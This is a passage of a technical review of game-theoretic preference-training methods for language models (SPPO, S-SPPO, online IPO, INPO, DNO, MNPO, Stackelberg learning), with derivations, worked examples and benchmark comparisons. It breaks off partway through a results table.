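### Two responses and two separate targets

The loss is easiest to compare with DPO's when there are only two responses and the judge is certain which is better. The winner's win rate against the other response is then one and the loser's is zero. Writing $h$ for a response's log-ratio divided by $\eta$, the loss is proportional to

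$$\big(h_w-\tfrac12\big)^2+\big(h_l+\tfrac12\big)^2=\tfrac12\big(h_w-h_l-1\big)^2+\tfrac12\big(h_w+h_l\big)^2.$$

The left side pushes the winning response's value toward $+\tfrac12$ and the losing response's value toward $-\tfrac12$. The right side splits the same loss into a term for the difference between the two values and a term for their sum.

DPO and IPO use only the gap between the scaled log-ratios of the preferred and rejected responses. They treat a gap of one the same whether the scaled log-ratios are $+0.5$ and $-0.5$ or $-2$ and $-3$, although in the second case the preferred response has become much less likely. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, which covers a widely used library for preference training, notes that DPO typically works by making the rejected response less likely rather than making the preferred one more likely. SPPO's loss has an extra term that penalizes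 the model when both responses become less likely.

In an early abstract of the SPPO paper, Wu and colleagues claimed that their method, unlike DPO and IPO, raises the likelihood of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The October 2024 abstract no longer contains that sentence.

At the step size Wu and colleagues used, $\eta=1000$, the extra term is weak. Suppose both responses have become $e^{50}$ times less likely. Their scaled log-ratios are then $-0.05$, so the loss pushes the winner up and the loser down with forces proportional to 0.55 and 0.45. A loss on the gap alone would push both equally, so even after a drop this large, SPPO only slightly favors restoring the lost probability.

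### One round with numbers

In each round, the current model writes five responses to every prompt. PairRM, the small pairwise judge, compares all of them, and each response's estimated win rate is its average over the five, counting a comparison with itself as one half. Suppose the judge gives these probabilities that the row's response beats the column's:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
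| Response 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.66 |
| Response 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.56 |
| Response 3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.50 |
| Response 4 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Response 5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.30 |

The trainer keeps response 1 as the winner and response 5 as the loser, and discards the other three. It selects them by PairRM's average raw score instead of the average probability, which gives the same choice here. The table contains a cycle (1 beats 2, 2 beats 4 and 4 beats 1), but the averages still rank the responses for this round. The cycle can affect training only over several rounds, as changes in the mix of responses change the averages.

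The targets for the log-ratios depend heavily on $\eta$. The last column shows what they would be if the trainer computed $Z_t$ from the five samples instead of using $\eta/2$.

| | $\eta=1$ | $\eta=1000$ | $\eta=1000$, computed $Z_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 | +0.16 | +160 | +1.6 |
| Response 2 | +0.06 | +60 | −98 |
| Response 3 | 0 | 0 | −158 |
| Response 4 | −0.02 | −20 | −178 |
| Response 5 | −0.20 | −200 | −358 |

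At $\eta=1$, SPPO's constant of 0.5 is close to the exact $\log Z_t$ of 0.507. At $\eta=1000$, SPPO uses 500, but $\log Z_t$ is 658. Exact multiplicative weights would then raise response 1's share of the probability among the five responses from a fifth to nearly one, and would make response 2 far less likely even though it wins more often than it loses.

Response 1 usually can't reach its target of +160, because a log-probability can't exceed zero. For example, if the response has 200 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.69, the same as a coin flip, its total is −139 and can rise by at most 139. The log-probability of Response 5 has no lower limit, so it could fall by 200.

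In practice, the regression behaves much like an ordinary policy gradient with the win rate as the reward. When a log-ratio has moved by 10 toward a target of 160, the error has shrunk by only 6%, so the push on each response stays almost constant and proportional to its win rate minus one half. The learning rate and the length of training therefore determine how far the model moves, and $\eta$ mostly keeps it from stopping early.

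### What Theorem 4.1 covers

Wu and colleagues prove in Theorem 4.1 that the duality gap of SPPO's average policy shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$ over $T$ rounds. The conditions are a long way from the experiments:

| | Theorem 4.1 | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Average over all rounds | Final policy |
| Number of rounds | Grows without limit | 3 |
| Step size | Shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$ | 1000 |
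| Regression | Exact fit for all responses | Approximate fit to two of five samples per prompt |
| Win rates | Exact | Estimated by PairRM |

The models that the SPPO team published on Hugging Face are likewise single checkpoints from individual rounds.

The standard regret bound for multiplicative weights shows how much the difference in settings matters. If a rival policy's KL divergence from the starting model is $D$, its win rate against the average policy is at most

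$$\frac12+\frac{D}{\eta T}+\frac{\eta}{8}.$$

At $\eta=1000$ the last term alone is 125, which makes the bound uninformative because a win rate can't exceed one. Lowering the step size wouldn't fix this for a three-round run, since the best choice of $\eta$ for a rival with $D=10$ still gives a bound of 1.79. Bringing that bound down to 55% takes 2,000 exact rounds with $\eta=0.2$.

The theorem shows that the goal of the idealized update is sensible, but it gives no reason to think that a model is near an equilibrium after three rounds. The main results also don't include a duality gap. Researchers could measure a lower bound on this gap by training a rival against the final policy with the same judge and reporting how often the rival wins.

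### The 2024 experiments

Wu and colleagues started from Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and used about 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, but not its responses. They split the prompts into three parts, one for each round. They did not train directly on GPT-4 judgments or human comparisons, though PairRM had already been trained on preference data. The baselines, iterative DPO and iterative IPO, used the same procedure with different losses.

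The table includes results on AlpacaEval 2.0, MT-Bench and Arena-Hard, a set of difficult open-ended questions on which an AI judge compares models.

| Benchmark | Method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | SPPO | 17.11 | 24.79 | 26.89 | 28.53 |
| | DPO | 17.11 | 23.81 | 24.23 | 22.30 |
| | IPO | 17.11 | 23.78 | 21.08 | 20.06 |
| AlpacaEval, raw | SPPO | 14.72 | 23.51 | 27.62 | 31.02 |
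| | DPO | 14.72 | 20.44 | 24.46 | 23.39 |
| | IPO | 14.72 | 20.77 | 23.38 | 22.47 |
| MT-Bench | SPPO | 7.51 | 7.21 | 7.49 | 7.59 |
| | DPO | 7.51 | 7.02 | 7.06 | 7.09 |
| Arena-Hard | SPPO | 12.6 | 18.7 | 20.4 | 23.3 |

After one round, models trained with the three losses score within about a point of one another on the length-controlled measure. SPPO then keeps improving and pulls ahead, while the other two end below their first-round scores. Progress is much smaller on MT-Bench than on AlpacaEval. SPPO's MT-Bench score falls in the first round and ends only 0.08 above the starting model's.

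SPPO's lead over DPO depends on which DPO run it is compared with. The company Snorkel had also trained a Mistral model for three rounds with iterative DPO and PairRM. That model scored 26.39 on length-controlled AlpacaEval, four points above Wu and colleagues' final DPO model and about two below SPPO. It nearly matched SPPO on MT-Bench, with 7.58, but trailed it on Arena-Hard, with 20.7.

Over three rounds of training, SPPO raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval from 22.92 to 31.73, 35.15 and then 38.77. Llama 3 70B Instruct scored 34.4 on the same leaderboard, and a March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 35.3. SPPO probably taught the 8B model to write in a way that the AlpacaEval judge prefers, since three rounds with a 0.4-billion-parameter judge are unlikely to have made it more capable than either of those models.

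#### IPO wins by the training judge

Wu and colleagues also used PairRM to judge the trained models against each other, and in the final round the IPO model beat the SPPO model. This is the most awkward result in the paper, because SPPO is designed to solve a game whose payoff is PairRM's judgment, and an exact equilibrium policy for that game could not lose to any other policy.

They attribute the loss to PairRM's preference for long answers. The lengths fit this explanation. On AlpacaEval, the final IPO model's answers were 28% longer than SPPO's and 65% longer than the starting model's.

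If they are right, SPPO produced the better assistant because it exploited PairRM less effectively. That is a respectable practical result, but it has little to do with reaching an equilibrium, since an exact solution of the PairRM game would also have exploited the preference for length. *RSPO* also warns that PairRM may be inaccurate on unfamiliar responses and that training can then overoptimize its errors.

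Later users have applied SPPO outside chat. *Recipe*, a community implementation in the reinforcement-learning library verl, reports that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 46.6 to 65.6 after 20 epochs of SPPO training. It reports no results for other methods, so the gain may not depend on SPPO's loss. It also uses verl's own scoring, which may differ from Qwen's official evaluation, and some of the gain could come from learning the expected answer format.

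### Confident verdicts on near-identical answers

SPPO uses the judge's probabilities as regression targets, so the judge needs to estimate them accurately as well as pick the right winner. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *S-SPPO* that PairRM often gives large margins to pairs of responses that mean almost the same thing. They measured similarity with a sentence encoder, a small model that maps texts with similar meanings to similar vectors. Even pairs with a similarity above 0.9 (where 1 means identical) could receive win probabilities near 0 or 1. The pattern was the same with three different encoders.

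A confident verdict on such a pair forces the model to make one phrasing much more likely than the other for no good reason. Chen and colleagues suggest that this noise explains why SPPO with Llama-3-8B got worse on some benchmarks from round to round. Its MT-Bench score fell from 8.01 to 7.97 and then 7.93, and its Arena-Hard score from 31.0 to 30.1 and then 29.8, while its AlpacaEval score kept rising. They call the Arena-Hard decline a severe collapse, though it was only 1.2 points.

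Their correction pulls both targets toward a tie. If $S$ is the similarity between the chosen winner and loser, the new win rate is

$$\hat P_c(y)=\frac12+(1-S)\Big(\hat P(y)-\frac12\Big).$$

If responses 1 and 5 in the example had a similarity of 0.95, their targets at $\eta=1000$ would shrink from +160 and −200 to +8 and −10. S-SPPO also adds a repulsion term to the loss. This term is lower when the model's internal vectors for the winner and loser point in different directions. Chen and colleagues worry that a model trained on many near-ties could otherwise lose the ability to tell responses apart.

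After three rounds, S-SPPO scored higher than SPPO on every benchmark they report:

| | Mistral-7B, SPPO | Mistral-7B, S-SPPO | Llama-3-8B, SPPO | Llama-3-8B, S-SPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled, GPT-4 judge | 28.53 | 30.84 | 38.77 | 40.95 |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled, GPT-4 Turbo judge | 34.90 | 36.13 | 44.79 | 47.46 |
| AlpacaEval, raw, GPT-4 Turbo judge | 39.46 | 40.26 | 46.84 | 52.19 |
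| MT-Bench | 7.59 | 7.66 | 7.93 | 8.22 |
| Arena-Hard | 23.3 | 23.9 | 29.8 | 31.5 |
| GSM8K | 44.0 | 44.2 | 78.2 | 78.9 |

The rows with the GPT-4 Turbo judge are the fairer comparison, because Chen and colleagues evaluated the published SPPO checkpoints themselves instead of copying the earlier scores. With Llama, correcting for length removes half of S-SPPO's raw advantage, since its answers are about 7% longer. Its Arena-Hard lead also shrinks to half a point if SPPO stops after its first round.

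In the ablation on Llama-3-8B, the corrected targets alone raised the length-controlled win rate from 44.79 to 46.16, repulsion alone raised it to only 45.20, and the two together raised it to 47.46. Repulsion's having any effect is surprising, because in the loss as printed, the squared error for response 1 in the uncorrected example starts at 25,600, while the repulsion term can't exceed one. Unless the code rescales the terms, the apparent benefit of repulsion may be variation between runs.

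The ablation also lacks a run that shrinks every target by the same amount, whether or not the responses are similar, so the gain could come partly from weaker targets in general. The correction is at least quick to run, since the encoder adds about five seconds to a 66-minute round, most of which is spent generating and judging responses.

#### Does the corrected game still have an equilibrium?

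Chen and colleagues prove that it does, for a version that shrinks each comparison according to the similarity of the two responses. Similarity is the same in both directions, so the two players' win rates still add up to one. The shrinking also never changes which response wins, provided the similarity is below one. A Condorcet winner therefore remains the equilibrium answer, but when preferences form a cycle, the proportions of the equilibrium mixture can change.

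The algorithm they ran instead multiplies the winner's and loser's entire margins by $1-S$, including the parts that come from comparisons with the other three responses. In the example with $S=0.95$ and no similarity between any other pair, the version in the proof would change only the comparison between responses 1 and 5, giving them win rates of 0.584 and 0.376. The algorithm gives them 0.508 and 0.490, which is arguably more sensible because two responses with the same meaning shouldn't have very different records against the rest. However, the convergence result doesn't apply to the algorithm.

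Similar meaning also doesn't guarantee similar quality. A general-purpose encoder may represent two solutions to a math problem almost identically when they differ by one minus sign, although only one is correct. Chen and colleagues point out that S-SPPO would only weaken the training signal in such a case, not reverse it, and the GSM8K scores show no harm. They still limit their claims to general conversation and suggest specialized encoders for advanced mathematics and code, where a weakened signal could hide the difference between a correct and an incorrect answer.

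## Pairwise losses for the same game

SPPO gives each response its own target, so it has to guess the normalizing constant. A loss that compares two responses to the same prompt doesn't need the guess, because the constant cancels, as it does in DPO. What remains is the gap

$$\Delta_\mu(y,y')=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\mu(y)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y')}{\mu(y')},$$

which measures how far training has raised $y$ relative to $y'$, starting from some anchor policy $\mu$. DPO anchors the gap at the reference policy and minimizes $-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta_{\text{ref}}(y_w,y_l))$. The game-based losses change the anchor, the size the gap should reach, or the source of the pairs.

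### Fresh pairs turn IPO into self-play

IPO (identity preference optimization), which Azar and others introduced in 2023, trains on a fixed set of pairs with the loss

$$\Big(\Delta_{\text{ref}}(y_w,y_l)-\frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2.$$

If a policy $\mu$ generated all the pairs, the exact solution is the best response to $\mu$ under a KL penalty with weight $\tau$, which is $\pi(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp(P(y\succ\mu)/\tau)$. This is not yet a game because $\mu$ is fixed.

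In *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024) let the current model write both responses in every pair. Training can then stop only at a policy that is the best reply to itself, which is the equilibrium of the penalized game. They also prove that the average gradient of online IPO points in the same direction as self-play in that game, a property online DPO lacks. When only two responses are possible, the penalized equilibrium is a stopping point for online DPO only if the judge prefers each equally often.

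The argument shows where online IPO can stop, but not that it converges, and it requires new pairs at every step. If a trainer instead collects a large batch, minimizes the IPO loss exactly, and repeats with the same reference, each new policy is the best reply to the previous one. In the earlier three-response cycle with a uniform reference, any small deviation from equilibrium then grows each round if $\tau$ is below about 0.096.

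IPO-MD, from the same paper, samples both responses from Nash-MD's geometric mixture, in which the reference has weight $\beta$. It stops at the same policy as Nash-MD-PG. That policy generally isn't the penalized equilibrium, but its mixture with the reference is an exact equilibrium for a slightly larger penalty, $\tau/(1-\beta)$. To deploy that mixture, a developer would have to run both models for every token.

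### INPO learns from single verdicts

*Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (INPO; Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) presents a loss designed for training in rounds. The loss keeps each new policy close to both the previous policy and the reference, which prevents the jumps. Its derivation has four steps.

1. Start from the mirror-descent update for the penalized game, $\pi_{t+1}(y)\propto m_t(y)\exp(\eta P(y\succ\pi_t))$. Here $\eta$ is the step size and $m_t\propto\pi_t^{1-\eta\tau}\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\eta\tau}$ mixes the current policy with the reference.
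2. Take logarithms for two responses and subtract. The normalizing constant cancels, which leaves $\Delta_{m_t}(y,y')=\eta\,[P(y\succ\pi_t)-P(y'\succ\pi_t)]$.
3. Minimize the squared difference between the two sides, averaged over pairs from $\pi_t$. The only policy that makes it zero is $\pi_{t+1}$.
4. Replace the unknown win rates with the judge's verdict on the pair, which gives the loss $(\Delta_{m_t}(y_w,y_l)-\eta/2)^2$.

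The last step removes the need to estimate a win rate for each response, which SPPO does. A single verdict is weak evidence of a response's win rate, but the opponents are random samples from $\pi_t$, so the verdicts on $y$ average out to $P(y\succ\pi_t)$ over many pairs. Zhang and colleagues prove that the losses in steps 3 and 4 differ only by a constant.

The proof requires both responses to be drawn independently from $\pi_t$, but in the experiments they aren't. Zhang and colleagues sampled eight responses per prompt and used a knockout tournament to find the best and the worst, which took 11 comparisons instead of the 28 needed for every pair. The best response almost always wins, so the results of its comparisons no longer average to its win rate. The loss just pushes the best response above the worst until the gap reaches a fixed size.

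In the notation used here, they set $\eta=200$ and $\tau=1/600$, so that fixed size is 100. At this step size, their convergence theorem allows a KL distance of more than 320,000 from the equilibrium after one round. As with SPPO, the theory guarantees little about a three-round run.

### The loss DNO derives and the one it runs

Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Nash Optimization* (DNO), aim at the game without a KL penalty in the payoff. Their derived loss keeps DPO's logistic shape but gives it a soft target:

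$$-z\log\sigma\big(\Delta_{\pi_t}(y_1,y_2)/\eta\big)-(1-z)\log\sigma\big(-\Delta_{\pi_t}(y_1,y_2)/\eta\big),$$

where $z=\sigma\big(P(y_1\succ\pi_t)-P(y_2\succ\pi_t)\big)$. The loss is lowest when the gap equals $\eta$ times the difference in win rates, which reproduces multiplicative weights. The pairs can come from any policy, including a stronger model, because the target depends only on how each response does against $\pi_t$.

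Rosset and colleagues didn't train with this loss because it needs an accurate win rate for each response. In each round, the model wrote five responses per prompt, and GPT-4-Turbo scored these and one of its own on a six-point scale. A winner had to score at least five and beat the loser by two points, or by one if the winner came from the model being trained. The update was ordinary DPO with the latest model as the reference. Rosset and colleagues acknowledge that this is a form of iterative DPO.

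The substitution changes the target, because DPO treats $z$ as one. The actual $z$ can't exceed $\sigma(1)\approx0.73$, since two win rates differ by at most one. Rosset and colleagues argue that rescaling the win rates and keeping only pairs with a large margin make the difference small. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) reimplemented the method and objected that a gap on a scoring rubric isn't a calibrated gap in win rates. When they varied the minimum margin from one to five points, the length-controlled win rate changed by at most 2.4 percentage points.

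GPT-4-Turbo also gave each response a single score, so the experiment couldn't have benefited from cyclic preferences within a prompt.

*REBEL* (2024) starts from rewards instead of a game. It uses least squares to fit the gap, anchored at $\pi_t$, to the difference between two rewards. If the reward were the win rate against $\pi_t$, this fit would be step 3 of INPO without the pull toward the reference. The paper leaves open whether a preference model would work better than a reward model.

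| Method | Anchor of the gap | Opponent | What the judge supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online IPO | Reference | Current model, resampled at every step | A verdict or probability per pair |
| IPO-MD | Reference | Mixture of current model and reference | A verdict or probability per pair |
| INPO | Mixture of $\pi_t$ and reference | $\pi_t$ | A verdict per pair |
| DNO, derived | $\pi_t$ | $\pi_t$ | A win rate per response |
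| DNO, as run | $\pi_t$ | $\pi_t$ and GPT-4-Turbo | A score per response |
| REBEL | $\pi_t$ | None | A reward per response |

### One pair under each loss

Suppose there are only two responses and the judge prefers the better one with probability $p$. Their win rates against any policy then differ by $p-\tfrac12$. Let $\tau=\beta=0.1$ and $\eta=10$, and consider the first round, when all the anchors are the same policy.

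| Loss | Target gap | $p=0.6$ | $p=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online IPO | $(p-\frac12)/\tau$ | 1 | 5 |
| INPO | $\eta(p-\frac12)$ | 1 | 5 |
| DNO, derived | $\eta(p-\frac12)$ | 1 | 5 |
| DPO | $\frac1\beta\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ | 4.1 | Infinite |

At $p=0.6$, every loss has a finite target for the gap, and its gradient reduces the gap if it exceeds that target. At $p=1$, DPO has no finite target, so its gradient always favors a larger gap. When the gap reaches 5, the IPO and INPO gradients are zero, but the DPO gradient is still 76% of its initial size. At a gap of 50, it is about 1%.

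The 0.6 column applies when the trainer averages many verdicts or uses the judge's probability, as Calandriello and colleagues did. With one verdict per pair, a narrow win looks the same as a certain one. Training would then push a network that memorized the pair toward a gap of 5 under IPO or INPO, and toward an infinite gap under DPO.

The settings INPO uses in practice reverse part of this comparison, because a squared loss restrains training only if its target is small enough to reach. With a target of 100, INPO's gradient with respect to the gap shrinks by only 10% as the gap grows from 0 to 10, while DPO's shrinks by 46% at $\beta=0.1$.

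### The game, the loss and the fresh samples

If the practical versions are all close to iterative DPO, their gains could come from solving a game, from a better loss function, or just from training on new responses. A few experiments hold one of these factors fixed.

Rosset and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of fresh samples. They ran three rounds of DNO on a 7-billion-parameter model, which raised its AlpacaEval win rate from 7.0% to 25.0%. They then pooled the pairs from all three rounds and trained the original model on them in one pass. That model reached only 18.3%, about the same as the 18.2% from offline DPO on other models' responses. Since the pairs were the same, the advantage of training in rounds came from using the pairs while they were fresh or from resetting the reference between rounds, which the single pass also removed. On MT-Bench, the single pass scored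 higher than the three rounds, 7.70 against 7.48.

Calandriello and colleagues report that online IPO and DPO did much better than offline versions with the same loss. But the online versions trained on prompts from XSum, the news dataset that also supplied the test prompts, while the offline versions apparently trained on comparisons of Reddit summaries. More relevant prompts may therefore explain part of the advantage. Tsai and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Lanchantin and others that training works about as well when the model that writes the responses is refreshed every few updates as when it is refreshed constantly.

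DNO also uses answers written by GPT-4. When Tsai and colleagues ran DNO on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct without GPT-4o's responses, the length-controlled win rate fell from 43.9% to 37.0%, the same as their offline DPO model's. The raw win rate barely changed. GPT-4o also scored the training responses and judged the test, so the drop may have more to do with resemblance to GPT-4o than with quality. Each result comes from a single run, and Tsai and colleagues didn't match the offline model's training budget to DNO's.

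The teacher's answers helped most when they could lose a comparison. Rosset and colleagues got a win rate of 16.1% with SPIN's rule that the teacher's answer always wins, compared with 25.0% without it. Tsai and colleagues also found that this rule did worse on the length-controlled measure.

#### Changing the loss while keeping the samples fresh

Zhang and colleagues compared losses over three rounds, starting from a supervised fine-tuned version of Llama-3-8B. They used a Bradley-Terry reward model and a pairwise preference model as training judges. GPT-4 Turbo judged the responses on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard.

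| Method | Training judge | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | | 16.0 | 10.2 | 7.52 |
| Iterative DPO | Bradley-Terry | 28.3 | 24.2 | 8.22 |
| INPO | Bradley-Terry | 37.6 | 34.7 | 8.27 |
| Iterative DPO | Pairwise | 28.5 | 29.6 | 8.29 |
| SPPO | Pairwise | 32.8 | 29.2 | 8.26 |
| INPO | Pairwise | 42.6 | 37.8 | 8.43 |

With the Bradley-Terry judge, which can't represent cyclic preferences, INPO still leads iterative DPO by 9.3 points on AlpacaEval, about two thirds of its lead with the pairwise judge. Most of INPO's advantage therefore doesn't depend on handling cycles. The pull toward the reference doesn't explain much of the advantage either, since removing it lowered INPO's score by only 2.2 points with the Bradley-Terry judge and 1.0 with the pairwise one.

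Tuning may explain some of the rest of INPO's lead over DPO, since Zhang and colleagues tried five step sizes for INPO but report no search for DPO. The lead shrank from 14.1 points to 6.4 when training started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already been through preference training.

Calandriello and colleagues tuned their methods more evenly and repeated each run three times. They trained a 770-million-parameter model to summarize news articles, generating fresh samples for every method and using PaLM 2 to judge the final comparisons. Online IPO beat online DPO in 60.8% of comparisons and Nash-MD-PG in 62.1%, and roughly tied with IPO-MD. Nash-MD-PG is also based on the penalized game but did no better than online DPO, so the form of the gradient seems to matter more than the underlying game. IPO's gradient uses both responses in a pair, which can make it less noisy, while Nash-MD-PG's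 uses only one.

Calandriello and colleagues take the result as a sign that IPO and IPO-MD are closer to a Nash equilibrium, but their settings make this doubtful. The best penalty for IPO was $\tau=1$, and at that value the exact equilibrium policy could raise the odds of one response over another by a factor of at most $e\approx2.7$ relative to the reference. Online IPO also beat a conventional RL model 79% of the time. An equilibrium policy could do that only if the SFT model beat the RL model at least 58% of the time, which is unlikely because the researchers chose the RL model by comparing it with the SFT model. Unless the code scales log-probabilities in a way the paper doesn't describe, online IPO had moved much further from the reference than the equilibrium policy would.

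None of these experiments shows a gain that requires the game formulation. A direct test would need a judge whose preferences are reliably cyclic, the same newly sampled response pairs for every loss, and a rival trained to beat each final policy. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* proves that standard iterative methods, which rely on the model's own samples, can have regret that grows exponentially with $1/\tau$ in bad cases.

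Online IPO is the simplest choice with a clear link to the penalized game if the trainer can generate responses throughout training. INPO suits training in rounds with a judge that only picks winners, and pairing random responses instead of the best and worst would bring it closer to its theory. If the judge scores each response, iterative DPO or REBEL uses the same information but isn't presented as a way to solve a game. DNO's recipe is worth considering mainly when a stronger model's answers are available and the trainer accepts a shift toward that model's style.

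## Games with more players, a turn order or several criteria

The losses described so far all assume a game in which two copies of a model answer simultaneously and a judge gives a single verdict. This game fits some uses poorly. A chatbot can reread and improve its first draft, and a judge working from a checklist may prefer one answer for its accuracy and the other for its brevity. Researchers have adapted the game to such cases and have also asked whether one opponent is enough.

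### A population of opponents

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (MNPO), argue that training against a single opponent makes a policy oscillate and explore too narrowly. (This is a different team from the one that developed SPPO.) In their game, $n$ policies compete, and each policy's payoff is its chance of beating the group minus a KL penalty. The players are interchangeable, so the target is a Nash equilibrium in which all of them use the same policy.

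That policy depends on what it means to beat the group, which Wu and colleagues describe in two ways. In one, the judge picks the best of all $n$ responses. In the earlier case, where 51% of people prefer A and 49% prefer B, the equilibrium policy for two players always answers A. With three players, if identical answers split the win, a player whose opponents both answer A wins a third of the time with A and 49% of the time with B. The equilibrium policy then answers A 53% of the time and B 47%. More players would then protect minority tastes, much as Cai and Zheng's game for several samples does.

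The algorithm uses the other version, in which a player receives its average pairwise win rate:

$$\pi_i^{(t+1)}(y)\;\propto\;\Big(\prod_{j\ne i}\pi_j^{(t)}(y)\Big)^{\frac{1}{n-1}}\exp\Big(\frac{\eta}{n-1}\sum_{j\ne i}P\big(y\succ\pi_j^{(t)}\big)\Big).$$

The average win rate against $n-1$ copies of a policy equals the win rate against one copy, so the shared equilibrium is the two-player equilibrium for any $n$. If all players start from the same model, the update is also plain multiplicative weights, and the proved rate of $1/\sqrt T$ for the average policy is the same as the rate already known for two-player self-play.

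In practice, the opponents are earlier checkpoints of the model, but they never write an answer. The current model writes both responses, a reward model picks the better one, and the checkpoints enter only through the anchor of the gap:

$$\Big(\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi(y_l)}-\sum_j\lambda_j\log\frac{\pi_{t-j}(y_w)}{\pi_{t-j}(y_l)}-\text{target gap}\Big)^2.$$

INPO already anchors the gap at a mixture of the current policy and the reference, so Wu and colleagues count it as a three-player method. MNPO adds a choice of older checkpoints for the mixture.

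Another version has three policies, each trained on its own reward model and anchored to the other two. Its payoffs no longer sum to a constant, so it has no convergence guarantee. The main runs started from Gemma-2-9B-it and lasted three rounds, with GPT-5-mini as the test judge.

| Method | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.15 | 44.97 | 6.49 |
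| DPO | 54.35 | 45.63 | 6.87 |
| SPPO | 55.97 | 43.89 | 6.86 |
| INPO | 56.09 | 48.03 | 6.95 |
| MNPO, past checkpoints | 57.27 | 52.26 | 7.03 |
| MNPO, three reward models, ArmoRM policy | 57.63 | 50.93 | 7.52 |
| MNPO, three reward models, Athene policy | 59.64 | 51.17 | 7.07 |

On AlpacaEval, MNPO scored 54.34 with two players, 57.27 with three and 57.42 with four. Most of the gain came with the third player, but INPO is also a three-player method by this count, and MNPO beats it by only 1.2 points. Wu and colleagues searched over step sizes and checkpoint weights for MNPO but ran INPO with its published settings, which could explain a gap of that size. MNPO's four-point lead on Arena-Hard is more impressive.

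With GPT-5-mini as the judge, the MNPO paper reports a spread of about 0.1 points over three runs. The starting model, which was not retrained, has a similar spread, so the runs were presumably repeated evaluations, and the variation between training runs is unknown. On AIME-24, a set of competition problems, MNPO scores 3.33%, which is one problem out of 30.

The main version of MNPO used ArmoRM, a reward model that scores each response, as its training judge. ArmoRM's preferences can't form cycles, so any gains from this version didn't come from handling cyclic preferences. The three-policy version got its best AlpacaEval score with the Athene reward model, which the single-policy version never used. When both versions use ArmoRM, the results are mixed, and the three-policy version trains three models instead of one.

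### One policy answers and another responds

Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, give the game a turn order. A Leader answers the prompt, and a Follower reads that answer before writing its own. The name comes from Heinrich von Stackelberg's model of markets in which one firm moves first. The objective is

$$\max_\pi\min_\omega\;\mathbb E\big[P(y\succ y'\mid x)\big]+\tau^F\,\mathrm{KL}(\omega\|\omega_{\text{ref}})-\tau^L\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

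where $y$ comes from the Leader's policy $\pi(\cdot\mid x)$ and $y'$ from the Follower's policy $\omega(\cdot\mid x,y)$. With both penalties positive and a reference that gives every response some probability, there is exactly one solution, called the Stackelberg equilibrium. Without penalties, there is always a solution in which neither player randomizes.

The Follower's advantage comes from seeing the Leader's actual answer. If the Follower knew only the Leader's probabilities, the Leader could play the ordinary equilibrium policy and still win half the time.

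Suppose 40% of people rank the responses A, B, C, another 35% rank them B, C, A, and the remaining 25% rank them C, A, B. A then beats B 65% of the time, B beats C 75% of the time, and C beats A 60% of the time. In the simultaneous game, the equilibrium policy answers A half the time, B 20% of the time and C 30% of the time. The sequential game goes differently:

| Leader's answer | Follower's best reply | Leader's win rate |
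|---|---|---|
| A | C | 40% |
| B | A | 35% |
| C | B | 25% |

The Leader always answers A, because A's worst loss is smaller than any other answer's, and the Follower answers C. The Leader's output is consistent, but it lacks the Nash equilibrium's guarantee that no rival wins more than half the time, since a rival that always answers C beats the Leader 60% of the time.

#### A second draft for the user

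Pásztor and colleagues mainly want to use the Follower at inference time, when a user can reject an answer and ask for another. The Follower takes each rejected answer as input. In the example, a user who keeps rejecting answers sees A, then C, then B. The table gives the chance that a random user has seen their favorite.

| Answers shown | Leader, then Follower | Independent draws from the Nash policy | Nash draws without repeats |
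|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 35% | 35% |
| 2 | 65% | 55% | 67% |
| 3 | 100% | 69% | 100% |

Their argument leaves out the last column, which shows that most of the benefit comes from not repeating an answer. The replies also move through the alternatives only if the preferences form a cycle. If A is a Condorcet winner, the Leader answers A and the Follower's best reply is A again, so in the 51-to-49 case the user who wants B never gets it.

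Pásztor and colleagues train one network to play both roles. On the Follower's turn, they show it the Leader's answer and ask for an improvement. They update both roles by gradient steps, which are larger for the Follower so that it keeps up with the Leader. The convergence guarantee applies only to the average policy.

They first trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with a preference model fitted to human annotations, and scored the results with that preference model. The Leader essentially tied with Nash-MD-PG, winning 50.3% of comparisons. The Follower beat the Leader's answers 60.5% of the time and Nash-MD-PG's single answers 59.4% of the time.

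That comparison sets a second draft against a first draft, so the second should have some advantage. But when Nash-MD-PG received its own answers with the same request to improve them, its revisions won only 49.3% of the time, while the trained Follower's revisions of those answers won 60.0% of the time. The training therefore evidently teaches revision. A stronger baseline would be the better of two Nash-MD-PG samples, as chosen by the judge. If the judge followed a fixed ranking, that choice would beat a single fresh sample two times in three, but this method would require a judge at deployment.

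At 8 billion parameters, with a 70-billion-parameter judge, the Follower raised AlpacaEval scores at the expense of following instructions exactly:

| Model | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | IFEval |
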